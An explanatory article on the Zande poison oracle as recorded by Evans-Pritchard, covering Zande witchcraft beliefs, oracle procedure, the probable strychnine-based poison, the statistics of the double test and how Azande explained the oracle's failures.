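# The Zande poison oracle and why belief in divination survives its failures

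## Who are the Azande, and why did they consult oracles?

The Azande (the singular and the adjective are "Zande") are a people of Central Africa. They live along the watershed between the Nile and the Congo, in what are now South Sudan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the Central African Republic. At the end of the twentieth century they numbered between three and four million. Anthropologists and philosophers know them mostly for their oracles. An oracle is a thing or procedure that people question because they believe it can answer. Azande most trusted *benge*, the poison oracle. A man gave poison to a fowl, put his question, and took the answer from whether the bird lived or died.

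The main account comes from the English anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard, who worked among the Azande of the Anglo-Egyptian Sudan between 1926 and 1930 and published *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* in 1937. Eva Gillies abridged the book in 1976, and her version is also in print in Portuguese as Evans-Pritchard (2005), *Bruxaria, Oráculos e Magia entre os Azande*. Evans-Pritchard wrote in the present tense, as anthropologists then did, but the past tense is safer because much of what he described was already disappearing when he arrived.

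### Princes, and then the British

The Sudanese Azande lived in thinly wooded savannah cut by streams. They grew eleusine (a kind of millet), maize, cassava and groundnuts, hunted, and collected termites when the insects swarmed. They could not keep cattle because of tsetse flies, but they kept chickens, mainly to use in the oracle.

A single royal family, the Avongara, ruled the Azande. Its members had led the conquest of the region, usually absorbing the peoples they found there rather than expelling them. The Azande never formed one state but lived in several kingdoms, each with its own Avongara king and separated from the others by wide belts of empty bush. Because no rule fixed the succession, an ambitious prince might leave to found his own kingdom. The king governed the central province himself and gave the others to his sons and younger brothers, or sometimes to rich commoners. These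 governors held courts, collected tribute and called men out to war. Their deputies settled small disputes, but serious cases, typically witchcraft and adultery, went to the prince's court, where his poison oracle decided them.

In 1905 British forces killed Gbudwe, the king of the area where Evans-Pritchard later did most of his work. The colonial government meant to rule through the princes, and Gbudwe's sons still held courts in the late 1920s, but a district commissioner had replaced the king. The princes no longer had wars to organise, and tribute shrank to small gifts, which people handed over almost in secret. The government put men to work on its roads instead of in the princes' fields. It also moved families from scattered homesteads into large roadside settlements to control sleeping sickness.

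The important change for the oracles was in the law. Government courts did not accept that witchcraft existed, refused oracle verdicts as evidence, and disallowed the compensation that a witch had once paid for a death. Azande found this hard to understand because they thought the courts were rejecting the only relevant evidence. Older men compared the present with Gbudwe's reign, which they remembered as a time when wives obeyed and the law worked. Both old and young continued to consult oracles.

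### What witchcraft explained

Most of the questions were ultimately about witchcraft, or *mangu*. Azande thought of it as a physical substance in the belly, which people described to Evans-Pritchard as a dark oval swelling near the liver. (He suspected that what they had seen in autopsies was the small intestine at some stage of digestion.) A man passed it to his sons and a woman to her daughters. Unlike sorcery, it worked without spells, rites or medicines. Because it could lie inactive, or "cool" as Azande put it, for a person's whole life, people cared little about who had it. A sick man wanted to know whether a particular neighbour was using it against him now.

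The Azande believed that the motive for witchcraft was always some ordinary bad feeling. Evans-Pritchard (1935), in *Witchcraft*, lists hatred, jealousy, envy and greed, and reports the Zande saying that these go ahead and witchcraft follows after. An accused man usually answered that he was very sorry and had no idea he had done it. He then blew some water from his mouth as a sign of goodwill, and this settled the matter. If the victim died, his kin might in earlier times take compensation from the witch or, rarely, get the prince's permission to kill him. Under British rule they had only vengeance magic, which they made against a witch they could not yet name.

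The Azande nonetheless knew that termites eat wood. The example Evans-Pritchard used to show this, in his second chapter, *The Notion of Witchcraft explains Unfortunate Events*, has become the best-known passage in the book.

A Zande granary was a heavy structure of beams and clay on wooden supports, and in the heat of the day people sat underneath it to talk, play a board game or do craft work. Termites gnaw at the supports, and after some years a granary may fall, sometimes on the people sitting there. Azande could say why it fell (termites) and why the people were under it (shade). Each explanation is complete, and a European would add only that the two events happened to coincide. Azande also wanted to know why this granary fell on these people at this moment, when it could have fallen with nobody beneath it, and their answer was that somebody had bewitched them.

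The same chapter describes a boy who knocked his foot on a stump in the path and whose cut then festered. Evans-Pritchard told him that he had been careless and that no witch had put the stump there. The boy agreed about the stump, but asked why he had missed it when he was watching for stumps, as everyone does, and why the cut had stayed open when cuts normally close quickly. Azande used a comparison from hunting to explain how physical causes and witchcraft worked together. When two men speared an animal, they shared the meat, and both counted as having killed it. If an elephant killed a man, the elephant was the first spear and witchcraft the second.

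Witchcraft had limits as an excuse. Expert potters blamed witches for their cracked pots, but a potter who had not learned his trade could not. If someone fell ill after breaking a taboo, people blamed the broken taboo rather than witchcraft. Nobody could plead witchcraft for lying, theft, adultery or disloyalty to a prince. Evans-Pritchard heard only one person try, over a lie told to him, and everybody present laughed.

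He thought that witches, "as the Azande conceive them, clearly cannot exist." He still thought the belief was useful, and the 1935 paper gives a practical reason for it. Of the causes that join to kill or injure a man, witchcraft is the only one that anybody can do something about. People cannot reason with termites or a buffalo, but they can ask a witch, who is a neighbour, to stop.

To do that, the sufferer needed the witch's name. Ordinary inquiry could not reveal it, because a witch did nothing that a witness could see and might not know that he had done it. The sufferer could easily list suspects from the people he was on bad terms with, but he needed an oracle to choose among them.

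### Four oracles and their ranking

Evans-Pritchard describes four main oracles. They differed in price, speed and standing.

| Oracle | How people read the answer | Cost | Who used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three sticks (*mapingo*) | Two short sticks lie side by side with a third on top; by morning the pile has held or fallen | Nothing | Anyone, but chiefly women and children |
| Rubbing board (*iwa*) | A wooden lid, pushed to and fro over a wet miniature table, slides or jams | Free for the owner's kin and close friends; a neighbour might give a knife, a ring or half a piastre | Only the owner, nearly always a man of middle age or older who had eaten the right medicines |
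| Termites (*dakpa*) | Branches of two kinds of tree stand overnight in a termite mound; the answer depends on which one the termites eat | Nothing | Men, women and sometimes children |
| Poison (*benge*) | A fowl dosed with poison dies or survives | The birds, and a poison that was expensive and often hard to get | Married men who headed households; very rarely an old woman of high standing |

The bottom of this ranking is less clear than the top. The three sticks come last if the oracles are ranked by the importance of the questions, since women and children asked them about their own affairs and no one could approach a witch based on the answer. Yet Azande considered the sticks quite reliable, above all on where to build a house. They trusted the rubbing board least. They knew that its operator could cheat, and they said that it answered so many questions that it was bound to be wrong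 sometimes. They considered its findings as reliable as those of witch-doctors, the specialists who danced in public and named suspects.

The board was convenient because a man could carry one in a bag and consult it on the spot. A guest might ask it whether to leave his host's house openly by day or slip away before dawn so that no witch could follow him. A host who woke to find his guest gone took no offence.

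Azande had much more respect for the termite oracle. They said that termites ignored household chatter and listened only to the questions people put to them. Evans-Pritchard calls it the poor man's poison oracle. It was slow, because each question took a night and a man could ask only a few at once.

The poison oracle was the final authority, but many people lacked the fowls needed to consult it. Few households owned more than a dozen grown fowls, and plenty had none. A poor man with a serious question had to persuade a kinsman, an in-law, a blood-brother or the prince's deputy to put it to the oracle for him.

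The poison oracle was expensive, so Azande used cheaper oracles to narrow the options first. A sick man with six or seven suspects would have wasted a lot of poison and birds if the guilty name came last. The rubbing board could go through the list in ten minutes, and he then put only the name it indicated to the poison oracle. Similarly, a man choosing among half a dozen building sites could let the termites pick one and confirm it with the poison oracle. Azande checked a verdict only with a higher-ranking oracle, so nobody took a poison verdict to the termites or a termite verdict to the rubbing board. Any important question about relations between two people had to reach the poison oracle in the end.

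That last step could overturn the earlier ones. At one session Evans-Pritchard attended, a man called Sueyo had already been identified through the rubbing board as the maker of the magic behind another man's violent illness. The questioner asked the poison oracle to kill the fowl if this was true. The fowl survived two doses, which cleared Sueyo, and the search for the sorcerer continued.

### What people asked

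Evans-Pritchard lists occasions on which custom required a man to consult an oracle. A man who failed to do so might lose standing or even face a legal penalty. Many of these occasions concerned the family. People asked why a woman had not conceived, where she should give birth, and whether she and the child would be safe. A man also consulted an oracle before taking a wife, before his son's circumcision, and before his daughter's marriage. When someone fell ill, people asked whether the patient would die and which witch was responsible. They also consulted oracles before going on a long journey or a big hunt, moving homestead, making a pact of blood-brotherhood, or starting vengeance magic.

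Princes asked oracles where and when to attack in war, whom to appoint as a governor, and whether to accept a gift. By the 1920s they were also asking what the British district commissioner would do next, and commoners were asking whether to take a job with a European.

Some men wanted an oracle's verdict before even a small venture. Others consulted oracles only about lawsuits, marriage, grave illness and death, where custom more or less required it.

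### What Evans-Pritchard saw for himself

Evans-Pritchard spent twenty months among the Azande. By his own account he had no interest in witchcraft when he arrived, but he took up the subject because they kept talking about it. He learned the language, worked mainly with two servants and two paid informants, and kept a supply of oracle poison at home, where his neighbours brought their fowls to use it. He also ran his own household by the oracle's verdicts and found that this worked as well as any other method he knew. He partly had to, since nobody would go hunting with him unless he could produce a favourable answer from the oracle.

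He watched ordinary consultations repeatedly over many months and could ask any adult about a detail that puzzled him. One of his photographs from 1927, the Pitt Rivers Museum's *Consulting the Zande benge oracle*, shows a man named Bandutua holding a fowl by the beak and pouring in the liquid while the questioner speaks to the poison.

On other matters Evans-Pritchard acknowledges that he relied mainly or wholly on what people told him. He travelled to the Belgian Congo to watch people gather the poison, but caught malaria and dysentery and had to go home before he saw it done. The king's court had stopped using the oracle to judge cases in the old way before he came. The nobles who could have told him most about it were charming hosts, but nearly all of them changed the subject whenever he asked about custom. His account of royal justice therefore probably owes a good deal to commoners,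 the older of whom remembered Gbudwe's reign as a golden age. The book also gives more of the men's view, because Zande women, apart from some old matrons, were shy with him and said little.

He also never saw anyone give the poison to a human being, though informants told him this had occasionally happened in the past. A man accused of a serious offence might offer to drink it after a test on fowls had gone against him, and in important cases involving princes the operators sometimes gave it to captive boys. If a boy collapsed, they could try to make him vomit it up with the king's consent.

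## How did the poison oracle give an answer?

Consultations usually took place in the bush at the edge of the gardens, far from the houses, where tall grass or bushes hid the party (Evans-Pritchard, chapter 8, *O oráculo de veneno na vida diária* in the Portuguese edition). Men walked that far partly for secrecy and partly to protect the poison. Fewer people who had broken a taboo would come near it there, and Azande thought witches had more trouble spoiling an oracle in the bush than at home.

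Azande usually consulted the oracle between eight and nine in the morning, when the dew had dried but the sun was still mild. They thought strong sun was bad for the birds and the poison, and said that poison left in it became too powerful. Old men with a lot of questions sometimes held a session at night in the courtyard, after the women had gone to sleep. Sessions could take place on any day except the day after the new moon.

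### Owner, operator and questioner

A session involved three roles. The owner supplied the poison, the operator mixed it and gave it to the fowls, and the questioner sat facing the poison and spoke to it. The questioner was nearly always the owner or a friend who had brought his own fowls. One man very rarely filled all three roles. The owner paid nobody, though he commonly gave an adult operator a fowl so that the operator could ask a question too.

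The operator had to be free of pollution, because Azande believed that contact with an unclean person, or even his presence nearby, would destroy the poison's power. He must not have had sex for five or six days. For three or four days he must not have eaten elephant, fish or two vegetables called *mboyo* and *morombida*, and he could not smoke hemp, though men disagreed about the exact number of days. Elephant and fish left a strong smell on the eater, and Evans-Pritchard guessed that the vegetables were forbidden because they cook down to a sticky, stringy paste. A man who did not want the job could say that he had eaten *mboyo*, which everyone understood as a polite way of saying that he had slept with a woman, whether or not he had.

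Mourners kept the same taboos, so an owner often picked a man or boy in mourning to operate the oracle, especially when someone had suddenly fallen ill and there was no time to abstain. Most operators were boys between twelve and sixteen, old enough to follow the food rules and young enough to be chaste. A photograph in the Pitt Rivers Museum shows one such boy at work, identified only as Tupoi's sister's son. The questioner also had to keep the taboos to sit close. Men who had not kept them stayed further back.

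Everyone with a question brought his own birds in a basket. Azande preferred young cocks and saved the hens for breeding, but they would use a chick two or three days old if they had to. A small son usually caught the birds while they were roosting the night before, because chasing them round the gardens at dawn would have alerted the women, the neighbours and perhaps a witch to the consultation. Old men advised against fully grown fowls, saying they died before the poison had heard the whole case.

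### Dosing the bird and addressing the poison

The operator went ahead of the others with a small gourd of water. He trampled the grass flat, dug a hole and lined it with a broad leaf to hold the poison. Then he made a grass brush, a leaf filter and a leaf cup, and stripped fibre to tie the legs of the birds that survived. When the others had arrived and agreed in low voices which bird would go first and how to word the question, he wetted the poison, a red powder. It fizzed, and he worked it into a paste with his fingertips.

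The operator took the fowl, folded its wings down over its legs and gripped it between his toes. He turned the brush in the paste, wrapped the filter round it, pushed the tip into the open beak and squeezed so the liquid ran down the bird's throat. Then he jerked its head up and down to make it swallow.

The questioner began to talk to the poison inside the bird. After about two minutes the operator usually gave a second dose. Two doses were enough for a small fowl, and a larger one got three. Azande had known birds to receive four, but never more. The questioner kept talking throughout, stopping now and then to order another dose or to tell the operator to shake the bird, which Azande thought would rouse the poison. After the last dose the operator picked the bird up by the legs and jerked it back and forth. The questioner argued with the poison some more, and if the bird was still alive,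 the operator put it on the ground and everybody watched it.

The speech to the poison had traditional refrains and figures of speech but no fixed formula. The questioner had to tell the poison every relevant fact, so he started a long way back and built up the case as he would before a prince. A single question could take five or ten minutes. He named the man whose question it was, pointed at him, and gave his father's name and where he lived. Anyone who thought he had left something out could interrupt. He beat the ground with a stick as he spoke. If he wanted the poison to ignore something (witchcraft, say, when he was asking only about sorcery), he might pull up some grass, show it to the poison and toss it behind him. In an adultery case he might describe how two navels had met and how the woman had brought her lover water to wash with. Between these details he repeatedly told the poison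 to kill the fowl if the claim was true and spare it if it was not.

The men behaved as they would in front of a superior. They tucked in their barkcloth, laid their spears flat and did not talk about other subjects. A man who had to leave early spat on a leaf and put it where he had been sitting. But when Evans-Pritchard asked whether the poison, *benge*, was a person, Azande found the question absurd, because *benge* has no hands, feet, head or belly. They considered it a thing and had no theory of how it could hear them.

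A few birds died straight after the first dose, but most showed little effect until the operator lifted and jerked them. A bird that was going to die then went into spasms, opening and closing its wings and vomiting. Others wandered off and pecked at the ground as if nothing had happened, and some seemed well until the operator put them down, when they collapsed. A badly affected bird seldom recovered, so the men usually knew the result after the operator had held the bird for about two minutes. When a fowl died, the operator often dragged it in a half-circle round the poison to show the poison the body. He cut off a wing as evidence and covered the rest with grass. The men took the surviving birds home, and nobody used the same bird twice in one day.

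### What the poison was

Evans-Pritchard brought some *benge* back to England, where a chemist, Professor R. Robinson, examined it. There was too little to identify definitely, but he found that the poison was an alkaloid (one of the nitrogen-containing compounds that many plants produce) and resembled strychnine in many of its reactions. He thought it probably contained two or more such substances. Botanists had not identified the plant, a forest creeper, when Evans-Pritchard wrote.

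The poison was probably *Strychnos icaja*. Robb (1957), in *The Ordeal Poisons of Madagascar and Africa*, lists *benge* among the plant's many local names and gives strychnine as its active substance. The name alone is weak evidence because, as Robb warns, people also used these names for the ordeal in general. The preparation is a better match. In Gabon, people grated the plant's mahogany-red root bark into water, which fizzed and then turned red. *Unveiling antiplasmodial alkaloids from a cumulative collection of Strychnos extracts*, a 2022 chemistry paper, describes the plant as a long-known ordeal poison in Gabon, Congo, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the Central African Republic, so its history and range also fit.

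Strychnine acts on the central nervous system. In Robb's account of fatal poisoning, violent convulsions alternate with periods of limp exhaustion, during which almost any stimulus can set off the next convulsion. This may explain why so many of the fowls showed no effects until the operator jerked them about. If so, a bird's survival may have depended partly on how it was handled, as well as on the dose.

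### Two birds for one question

An important question required tests on two birds. Azande called the first test *bambata sima* and the second *gingo*, and in the second they reversed what death and survival meant. Suppose a man wanted to know whether X had committed adultery with his wife. The questioner told the poison to kill the first fowl if X was guilty. If the fowl died, he told the poison to confirm the verdict by sparing the second. If it lived, he told the poison to confirm X's innocence by killing the second. A verdict was therefore valid only if one bird died and the other lived.

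| First fowl | Second fowl | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dies | Lives | Valid: X is guilty |
| Lives | Dies | Valid: X is innocent |
| Dies | Dies | Contradictory, so invalid |
| Lives | Lives | Contradictory, so invalid |

The questioner could word the first test so that death meant either "yes" or "no", but he usually chose "yes". If the result was invalid, he had to ask again on another day.

In practice Azande often stopped at one bird or put off the second test. A man might begin paying bridewealth (the spears he gave to his bride's father) after one favourable test and leave the other for months, as long as he completed it before she came to live with him for good. An earlier answer from a lesser oracle could replace one of the tests. If two birds had died in answer to two different questions, a third bird that lived could confirm both answers. A quick, decisive death often satisfied people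 without any check. So did evidence that the poison killed some birds and not others. If four fowls lived and the fifth died, each on a separate minor question, the fifth death showed that the poison could kill, which made the other four answers acceptable. Evans-Pritchard considered both tests essential only for questions about relations between two people, above all legal ones.

### Eight fowls in one session

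He printed the full record of two sessions he attended. The one below is the session that cleared Sueyo, and he calls it entirely successful. It dealt with three men's problems: Mekana's wife was in danger from some bad influence, X's mother was seriously ill, and Kisanga wanted to find the sorcerer who had made him violently sick. A fowl's death meant "yes", except with the first and fourth fowls.

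| Fowl | Question | Doses | Result | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the danger to Mekana's wife come from her grandfather's home (fowl dies) or from Mekana's own (fowl lives)? | 1 | Died | Her grandfather's home |
| 2 | Did Sueyo make the magic against Kisanga? | 2 | Lived | No |
| 3 | Is Basa causing the illness of X's mother? | 2 | Lived | No |
| 4 | The first question reversed: Mekana's home (fowl dies) or the grandfather's wives (fowl lives)? | 2 | Lived | The grandfather's wives |
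| 5 | Are Y's wives causing the illness of X's mother? | 1 | Died | Yes |
| 6 | Does Kisanga's sorcerer live on our side of the new part of the government settlement? | 2 | Lived | No |
| 7 | Does anyone else threaten Mekana's wife, or will those women go on harming her after they have blown water? | 2 | Lived | No |
| 8 | Did Y himself encourage his wives? | 1 | Died | Yes |

The men took turns instead of settling one problem at a time. This was good manners, but Azande also thought the poison needed time to go over a question before it confirmed its answer. They also watched the pattern of deaths. The first death showed that the poison was strong enough to kill, and the survival of the second fowl showed that it did not kill everything. The last death showed that the poison had kept its strength.

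"Successful" here means that the poison discriminated and that none of the answers clashed. Only the first and fourth fowls made up a complete double test. Mekana acted on the result by asking his father-in-law to have the women of the household blow water, taking care not to accuse any particular woman. Evans-Pritchard found Mekana's question odd because it left out the possibility of a witch from a third household, but Mekana was sure that the witch belonged to one of the two. X's accusation, that Y had set his wives to bewitch an old woman, was more serious. His evidence was two single deaths, so by Evans-Pritchard's own rule he needed further tests.

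In the other session, five of the eight fowls died, and the session ended when the poison ran out. In one test, a bird survived, which meant that a man called Bamina would not die if he moved to another settlement. A second bird had to die to confirm this, but it survived too, so the result was invalid.

### Why Evans-Pritchard ruled out cheating

Doses varied, even between birds of the same size, and people in England who heard about the oracle usually assumed that the operator used the dose to fix the result. In his next chapter, Evans-Pritchard gives many reasons for thinking they were wrong.

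Some of the arguments against cheating concern motive. By the time Evans-Pritchard observed the oracle, its verdicts carried no weight in court, and most questions were about the health of the questioner and his family. If a man who believed in witchcraft rigged the answer, he would have been hiding the name of the witch who was killing him from himself. If he rigged a marriage question to get the girl he wanted, he would expect her to die soon after the wedding. This argument is good for the sessions that Evans-Pritchard saw but weaker for the old lawsuits, where other people's compensation depended on the result.

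The operator also seems to have had little opportunity to cheat. He worked in public, with interested men sitting a few feet away and largely telling him what to do. He belonged to no guild with secrets to protect, since most grown men knew how to operate the oracle and would have recognised a trick. He was often a boy with no stake in adult quarrels. Judging by the operator's face and manner, Evans-Pritchard thought he knew no more than anyone else about how the test would turn out. Evans-Pritchard also saw results that went against the operator's interests, some in which the bird died and some in which it lived.

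Azande did not think that this kind of cheating was possible. They readily accused men of cheating with the rubbing board but never with the poison, because they believed that *benge* was no ordinary poison and worked only as part of a proper consultation. Evans-Pritchard asked one man what would happen if an operator kept on dosing a fowl that had to live for the answer to be right. The man supposed that it would burst sooner or later. He would not accept that the extra poison would kill it, unless somebody suddenly reversed the question, in which case it would die at once. Azande did worry that a man might kill a chicken at home, cut off a wing and claim that he had consulted the oracle, so a man consulting the oracle on official business normally took two or three witnesses.

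Evans-Pritchard says that when people tested the same question twice, the results contradicted each other nearly half the time. This is probably the best evidence that nobody had real control over the birds, since anyone who did could have made the results agree much more often.

These arguments are stronger against deliberate fraud than against unconscious influence. The questioner watched the bird's condition while deciding when it needed another dose or shake. If the normal number of doses seemed to have no effect, he might order one more, because Azande wanted to see some reaction as a sign that the poison had heard. He also often expected a particular answer.

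Evans-Pritchard did have evidence that the dose alone did not decide whether a fowl died. *Oracles* (Leeson, 2014), an economist's study of the Zande material, quotes his comment on the eight-fowl session that the number of doses "is not the sole determining cause of death". In that session a tiny chick survived two doses and a much larger chicken died after one, and he had often seen large fowls die and small ones recover after equal doses. These observations are more useful than the session's overall count, in which three birds died after one dose and five survived two. That count proves little, because a bird that dies after the first dose never gets a second.

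### The arithmetic of the double test

Suppose that nobody steers the result, that every fowl has the same probability *p* of dying, and that one bird's fate does not affect the next's. In the adultery example, a guilty verdict requires a death followed by a survival, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*). An innocent verdict requires a survival followed by a death, which has the same probability. The chance of getting a valid verdict is therefore 2*p*(1 − *p*), and the rest of the time the two results contradict each other.

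Leeson cites a count from the full 1937 edition of 49 tests that Evans-Pritchard watched, in which 22 fowls died and 27 lived. The chance that a fowl dies, *p*, is therefore about 0.45, and the chance that a double test gives a valid verdict is about 49%. Both birds would live in 30% of double tests and both would die in 20%. On average, a man would need about two double tests, or four fowls, to get a usable answer, and nearly two of the birds would die.

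Evans-Pritchard also reported a contradiction rate of about half. The agreement is encouraging, but it is not a demanding test of the model, because the share of valid verdicts, 2*p*(1 − *p*), can never exceed one half and falls slowly as *p* moves away from 0.5. A poison that killed only 30% of fowls would still give valid verdicts 42% of the time. Forty-nine birds is also a small sample, consistent with a true death rate anywhere from roughly 0.3 to 0.6.

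In valid double tests, guilt and innocence are equally likely whatever the value of *p*. If the poison killed nine birds in ten, only 18% of double tests would be valid, but half of those would convict and half would acquit. A biased coin gives fair results in the same way if you toss it twice, count heads-tails as one answer and tails-heads as the other, and ignore the tosses that match. A badly balanced poison wastes more chickens but doesn't skew the valid verdicts, so it hardly matters to a completed double test that 22 and 27 are close to an even split. That closeness impresses Leeson, who argues that the oracle was a useful way to settle quarrels.

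If both birds got poison from the same strong packet, their fates are linked and contradictions become more common, but the two valid results remain equally likely. So when the oracle gave a valid verdict on a man accused of adultery, it was equally likely to find him guilty or innocent, whether or not he had done it.

The oracle works like a fair coin only if the first and second fowls are equally likely to die, which was not always true in practice. Evans-Pritchard noticed that Azande sometimes gave fewer doses in the second test than in the first. They did this to save expensive poison. They used the second bird only to check that the oracle had been working properly, and thought one or two doses would test this as well as three or four.

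For example, suppose the chance of death was 0.5 in the first test and 0.4 in the second, and death in the first test meant guilt. A guilty verdict would then have probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and an innocent one 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, so 60% of valid verdicts would be guilty. If the questioner worded the first test so that death meant innocence, 60% would be innocent. The 0.4 is invented, and nobody measured how much the smaller doses changed the death rate. The bias could sometimes run the other way. In the only complete double test of the eight-fowl session, the second bird got more poison because the first had died after one dose.

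Single tests are a bigger problem for the idea that the oracle worked like a fair coin, because Azande used them so often and nothing in them cancels out the strength of the poison. Questioners usually worded the question so that the fowl's death meant "yes". If a packet killed 70% of fowls, a man who asked once in this way whether a neighbour was guilty would get a "yes" 70% of the time. Azande used the same poison in two or three sessions and knew that it weakened, so the same accusation, tested once, was more likely to be upheld with a fresh packet than with a used one.

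## What did Azande say when an answer was wrong?

About half of all double tests ended in a contradiction, so a man who regularly consulted the poison oracle saw it fail many times. Azande openly acknowledged this. They expected contradictions and had explanations ready, mostly drawn from their other beliefs. For example, they might say that a witch had interfered or that somebody had handled the poison too soon after eating elephant.

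Evans-Pritchard called these explanations secondary elaborations. They account for a failure from within a belief and leave the belief intact. He heard many of them because he used to argue with Azande about the oracle. Sometimes they told him that it worked, sometimes they explained the failure away, and sometimes they politely pitied him. He also struggled to put his objections into Zande, which had no ready way to express doubts its speakers did not have.

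*A pluralist agenda for postgraduate economics* opens with Evans-Pritchard's summary of how Azande explained wrong answers. They could see as well as anyone that a false prophecy needed explaining, but when experience contradicted one mystical notion, they explained the contradiction "by reference to other mystical notions". By mystical notions he meant beliefs about powers that nobody can observe, such as witchcraft.

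An answer could fail in three ways. The results from the two fowls in a double test could contradict each other, two different oracles could disagree, or later events could prove a verdict wrong. Azande said the most about contradictory tests and about packets of poison that killed every bird or none.

### The eight excuses

Evans-Pritchard lists eight causes that Azande gave for the poison's failures.

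| Excuse | When Azande used it | How they regarded it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong variety of plant | Newly gathered poison killed every bird | Routine |
| Broken taboo | The poison killed nothing | The usual explanation for dead poison |
| Witchcraft | Both birds died, or both lived, in answer to one question, although the poison was clearly working | The usual explanation for wrong verdicts |
| Anger of the forest's owners | Newly gathered poison killed nothing, and the gatherer was sure he had kept the taboos | Rare and seldom believed |
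| Age | A packet had lost its power after long storage | Disputed |
| Anger of ghosts | The gatherer had forgotten to give his father a share of the poison | Occasional |
| Sorcery | Wrong verdicts, as with witchcraft | An alternative to witchcraft, with no pattern of its own |
| Over-use | A packet had already served for several sessions | Accepted by everyone |

Azande called poison foolish if it killed every bird. They recognised two varieties of the creeper, *nawada* and *andegi*, and said that *andegi* killed fowls whatever the question was. A man who found that he had gathered *andegi* did not look for another cause. He wrapped it in leaves and hid it for a few months to cool. If it still killed everything, he threw it away or tried to find out whether witchcraft was to blame. This explanation worked only for new poison. If a packet of poison had already given good answers, it had to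 be *nawada*, so when it started killing every bird, people usually blamed witchcraft.

Poison that killed nothing was a more common problem. If four medium-sized fowls in a row came through unharmed, the men ended the session and later threw the poison away. They usually concluded that somebody had broken a taboo, which permanently ruined poison. By the 1920s this was easy to believe, because many people in the Sudan bought their poison from Azande in the Belgian Congo and could not know who had handled it on the way.

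Azande blamed witchcraft when the poison plainly worked but the two answers to a question contradicted each other. If a bird had already died that morning, they knew the poison was strong enough, so the trouble probably lay with that one question. They reasoned that a witch would interfere only with a question that concerned him. The men therefore usually went on to other questions and returned to this one another day, stopping the session only after a long run of errors. Sometimes they paused to ask the poison whether witchcraft was troubling it. They put this question to the suspect packet of poison itself, never to a different packet.

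Azande could also blame the operator's luck. They thought that if he had witchcraft about him, he could pass his bad condition on to the poison by touching it.

When the oracle failed to identify a witch, Azande took the failure as a sign that a witch was at work. Evans-Pritchard thought the errors supported people's faith as much as the valid verdicts did. If the oracle went wrong only when something interfered with it, it must be accurate otherwise.

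Azande did not accept every excuse. When a gatherer blamed the owners of the forest, or said a stranger must have polluted the poison on the journey home, people suspected him of trying to avoid blame for breaking a taboo. Many Azande told Evans-Pritchard that poison did not lose its power with age and that there must be another cause. An excuse had to fit both the behaviour of the birds and the history of the packet, but there were eight excuses to choose from, and people could generally find one that fit.

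Over-use was the least controversial excuse. Poison lasted for at least two sessions, and good poison for three or four. After that people said it was finished and did not look for a witch. In this excuse, as in the ones about age and the wrong plant, Azande treated *benge* much as a chemist would, as a substance whose strength varies. They also knew that water weakened it and that a dog might die from eating a poisoned fowl. They still did not think of it as an ordinary poison. Evans-Pritchard thought this was because each of these facts came up in a different situation and nobody had a reason to put them together, as he did when he wrote his book.

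Azande gave the same main explanations for wrong answers as for ordinary misfortunes. Witchcraft, which they blamed for spoiled tests, was also their usual explanation for a failed groundnut crop or an illness. Evans-Pritchard compares this to an English person saying that the crop has blight or that somebody has caught influenza.

### Birds that died slowly

In *Spiders In and Out of Court*, a study of another kind of divination, Zeitlyn stresses that operators could not manipulate *benge* and that its answers left little room for interpretation. The answer was clear when a bird dropped dead or walked away pecking, but some birds did neither, and Azande thought it took experience to interpret them.

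A fowl that seemed to have survived might die later in the grass, or even after its owner had taken it home. If a bird was slowly dying and then suddenly recovered, there was some bad influence on the operator. If it died after a long series of spasms, as though the poison could not make up its mind, a witch was probably trying to sway the verdict. Young men were often unsure what to make of such cases, but their elders seldom were. One man, Mbira, boasted that he had talked to an apparently dead fowl so forcefully and sensibly that it came back to life. (Evans-Pritchard never saw this happen.)

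Azande also believed that the oracle might see more than the questioner had asked about. If a man asked whether he would fall ill this month when the danger lay in the next, they thought the poison would try both to answer him and to warn him, and the result might look confused. People normally waited for a clear verdict before they acted, so an unclear one gave them something to discuss but did not commit them to anything.

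### Where should Bamina live?

The session that ended when the poison ran out is the best example of people working out an explanation on the spot. A man called Magadi had died, and the first fowl's death meant that X (Evans-Pritchard withholds his name) should keep the mourning taboos until vengeance magic had killed the person responsible. The second fowl's death meant that X would die if he kept them. These answers conflicted, because X could not see the vengeance through if he was dead. Somebody suggested that the conflict arose because Magadi had died of leprosy and nobody should avenge such a death. The others rejected the idea.

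The third fowl settled a question about a man with an ulcer, and the next four were for Bamina, who had just built a new homestead.

| Fowl | Question | Result | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Will Bamina die if he lives in his new homestead? | Died | Yes |
| 5 | Will he die if he stays in his old one? | Died | Yes |
| 6 | Will he die if he moves to Ndoruma's settlement? | Lived | No |
| 7 | Was the last answer true? | Lived | No |

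By this point the poison had killed four birds and then spared two on the same question. By the usual rule, the men should have suspected a witch of blocking the answer, but nobody in Evans-Pritchard's record suggests this. One man said that the oracle was tired, like a chief who has been hearing cases for hours. Another said that it had seen a serious misfortune ahead of Bamina, something short of death, and was warning him. Tiredness is not among the eight excuses. The second suggestion excused the oracle altogether by treating the contradiction as a message.

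The men took the combined verdicts as a bad sign and began to discuss who was threatening Bamina. Mbira thought it was a sorcerer. He argued that a witch leaves a man alone once he has moved away, whereas this danger seemed to follow Bamina from place to place. So for the eighth question, they asked whether a man called Pilipili or Bamina's former son-in-law, who had taken back the spears he paid as bridewealth, was using witchcraft or bad magic against Bamina. The fowl died, which meant yes.

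Chance can explain the contradiction, since both birds survive in about three double tests out of ten. The men started with a result that was invalid under their own rules and ended up with two suspects. The final answer was of limited use because the question covered two men and two methods and nobody had confirmed the answer with a second bird, and Bamina still did not know where it was safe to live.

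Azande also made up explanations to suit the case rather than relying only on a fixed list. Others present might reject these explanations. Evans-Pritchard printed only two sessions in full, so it is hard to say how often people improvised.

### When two oracles disagreed

When two kinds of oracle disagreed, Azande accepted the answer of the higher-ranking one. For example, when the poison oracle cleared Sueyo, the men concluded that the rubbing board had been wrong. Azande blamed many of the board's mistakes on operators who had recently slept with their wives.

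An owner whose board was often wrong decided that it had grown cold. He treated it with fresh medicines and buried it under a busy path for two days, asking it as he did this why it told lies. After digging it up, he rubbed it with soot from burnt *benge* and told it to speak the truth as *benge* did.

The termite oracle's failures needed even less explanation. If the termites ate neither branch, Azande took this as a refusal to answer, and the questioner tried another mound. If they ate both in roughly equal amounts, people might say the termites had just been hungry, though some blamed witchcraft or a broken taboo.

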